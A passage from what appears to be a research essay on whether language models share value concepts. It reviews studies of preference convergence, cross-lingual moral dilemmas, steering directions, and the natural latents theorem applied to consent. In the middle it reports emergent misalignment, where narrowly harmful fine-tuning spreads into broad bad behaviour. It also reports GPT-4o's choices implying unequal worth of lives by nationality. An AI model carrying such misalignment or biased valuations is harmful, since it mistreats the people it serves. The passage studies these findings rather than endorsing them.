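Models' choices provide more evidence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model values each outcome. More capable models had more similar values. Linear probes could also predict these values from a model's activations, and did so more accurately in larger models. But the study measured convergence only in the choices, so the models might represent the outcomes quite differently. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data caused the convergence.

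Noise may also contribute. Larger models choose more consistently, and random inconsistency makes any two sets of preferences look less alike. If two models' true values correlate at r, and shares ρ₁ and ρ₂ of the variance in their measured values are not noise, the measured correlation is

r · √(ρ₁ρ₂).

With r = 0.9, the measured correlation is 0.45 when both shares are 0.5, and 0.81 when both are 0.9. The similarity would nearly double without any change in the underlying values.

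People would not endorse all of the shared preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even stronger agreement. They used 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit to write 15,000 questions, each with four actions that express different values in Schwartz's theory. For five American and five Chinese models, they recorded how often each model chose each of ten values. The correlation between every pair of models was 0.99 or 1.00. Among 47 people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

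Part of this contrast is statistical. Each person answered only about 107 of these questions, so the measured share for a value that someone chooses 10% of the time has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The correlations also compare only ten totals per model, so two models could have the same totals but choose different actions in individual cases. Some actions may also have been better advice than others, which would explain why the average person's choices correlated at 0.99 with the average model's.

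Models can match people's average ranking of values without matching how much people vary. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' value profiles sit at the edge of the human range and vary less than those of any human population. Huang and colleagues also found that models rank the values much as people do on average, but with more extreme scores.

### The same dilemma in six languages

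Another kind of test varies the language and keeps the model the same. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in six languages. On one benchmark, native speakers of each language had supplied the correct answers. The models' agreement with those answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, between 0.57 and 0.63 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

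Translated dilemmas can test for redundancy because an English dilemma and a faithful Hindi translation describe the same act. If a network had a single latent for whether the act is permissible and could infer it from either version, it should give the same verdict on both. Farid and colleagues found that judgements differed substantially between languages, and their checks suggested that the translations largely preserved the meaning.

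The network's answers may differ between languages because models understand some languages less well. This is likelier than the network switching to the moral norms of each language's speakers, because then we'd expect it to agree well with native speakers in every language, and it doesn't. People's answers may also be harder to predict in some languages than in others.

The explanations varied less than the verdicts. In Qwen3.5-27B, the model Farid and colleagues studied most closely, reasoning about consequences was most common in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was more common. A second language model classified these explanations, and its ratings agreed fairly well with an expert's on a small sample. Because a written explanation may not reveal what produced the verdict, the finding is stronger evidence of a common style of moral argument than of a common moral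 latent.

### From concept to action

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing the concept's representation and checking whether the output changes. Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to a model's activations while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 model-foundation pairs, the foundation's score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount they added.

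This shows that the directions can influence answers, but not that the models normally rely on them. Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to other behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' study, the values that models expressed in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices of action, and the correlation for people was little better, at 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson also removed a foundation's direction, which tests reliance more directly, but did not compare the effect with that of removing a random direction.

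Researchers have also studied directions for harmful behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had similar "misalignment directions", with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes how general this finding is. In that study, removing a model's own direction after fine-tuning on bad medical advice made it less misaligned, but removing the direction from a version of the same model fine-tuned on insecure code made it more misaligned.

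*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model. Three of the five attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to the misalignment were in the same places in all three versions, and their activations could partly substitute for one another. But the three versions started from identical weights, so they would probably have had much in common whatever data they were fine-tuned on. Neither this result nor the dispute over directions is much evidence of whether independently trained networks represent harm alike.

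There is little direct evidence that models share value representations. The best comes from the comparison across four model families, but that study didn't translate moral representations from one network to another or test whether those representations screen observables off from one another.

### Whether a person consented

Another way to approach the question is to ask whether a particular value concept meets the conditions of the natural latents theorem. Suppose a neighbour drives off in Maria's car, and we want an AI to know whether Maria consented.

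Consent would satisfy redundancy only if each observable alone determined whether Maria had consented. A security video of the neighbour driving away doesn't determine this. A message from Maria that reads "Fine, take it" nearly does, unless he had threatened her. Her anger that evening might mean that she never agreed, or that she agreed and he scratched the car.

Consent doesn't mediate between these observables either. Even if we know that Maria consented, a video of the car scraping a gatepost makes her anger more likely. This failure matters less, because if consent were redundant, that alone would ensure that any mediating latent determines whether she consented.

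Redundancy is therefore the condition to worry about. Suppose consent is present in half of cases, and each of two observables indicates it correctly 90% of the time. Each observable alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about consent. Even if the AI's latent mediates perfectly, the theorem allows up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty about consent, out of a possible 1, so it guarantees almost nothing.

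If each observable instead consists of five clues that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote is right about 99.1% of the time. The uncertainty then falls to at most 0.07 bits for each observable, and the theorem's bound falls to about 0.14 bits.

However, clues about consent are often misleading in the same way. If the neighbour threatened Maria, her message, her calm manner and her statement to the police may all indicate that she agreed. More clues of this kind would determine only whether she appeared to consent. The theorem would then guarantee that the AI's latent contains apparent consent, which differs from real consent in the cases we'd most want an AI to detect.

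A commenter on the natural latents paper noted that if an AI's latent mediates and a human concept is redundant, the AI could gather new information and people could in principle work out what they care about from its latent, without seeing the observations themselves. The commenter's concern was that people often care about things that data from typical sensors don't come close to determining. For example, Maria's state of mind might settle whether she consented, but no camera records it.

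In their reply, the authors accepted the point but predicted that updating on new information would also run into the tiny-mixtures problem, since the AI and the person would agree only approximately. Their version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction, partly avoids the problem. The reply didn't include a way to recover what the sensors miss. Elsewhere in the discussion, one author said that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably deeply confused about both natural abstractions and language.

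### Shared text as a rival explanation

Shared training data is a stronger rival explanation for convergence on value concepts than on object concepts. To test whether a model's concept of a dog depends on human descriptions, researchers can compare a language model with a vision model trained only on photographs. They can't easily do the same for consent, because a photograph of someone driving a car looks much the same whether or not the owner agreed. Language models learn about consent mainly from what people have written, so two models may represent it similarly because they learned from the same laws, novels and arguments.

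Further training is another influence that models share, because developers train them to give answers that people approve of. Huang and colleagues attribute the uniformity of models' choices to this training. It can't explain all of the convergence, because Yu and colleagues also found moral directions in base models, which haven't had this training.

The test materials also come largely from language models. GPT-5 mini wrote most of Yu and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Reblitz-Richardson's candidate sentences from handwritten examples, and GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the actions in Huang and colleagues' questions. People checked some of this material, but it may still present moral concepts the way language models typically do, which would make models look more alike.

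Farid and colleagues offer some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They traced more than 26,000 responses to training data and found that only about 3% of the text overlapped verbatim. The kinds of sources also varied with the language of the response, although the reasoning was similar. The models therefore weren't just reciting moral arguments. But a model can learn a common view from its training data without quoting it. Each model had also learned all six languages, so its moral reasoning in Hindi might come mainly from English text.

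Text contains redundant evidence about what people value. A news story might describe someone taking Maria's car and then report the aftermath. If she hadn't consented, the first half might mention a broken window and the second an arrest. Readers can often infer from either half whether she consented, which helps them predict the other half. A network with limited capacity that learns to predict such stories should therefore tend to represent consent.

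Two networks could learn the concept from entirely different stories, provided that both sets reflect the same human practice of asking permission and objecting when someone ignores a refusal. Shared text and a natural latent would then be compatible explanations for the convergence, because the latent would be a regularity in what people write.

This makes it plausible that language models learn concepts of value close to those in human writing, but it gives much less reason to think that a mind that never saw human text would. It also doesn't solve the problem of apparent consent. If the owner consented under a threat that never came to light, both halves of the story will describe a neighbour who borrowed a car with permission.
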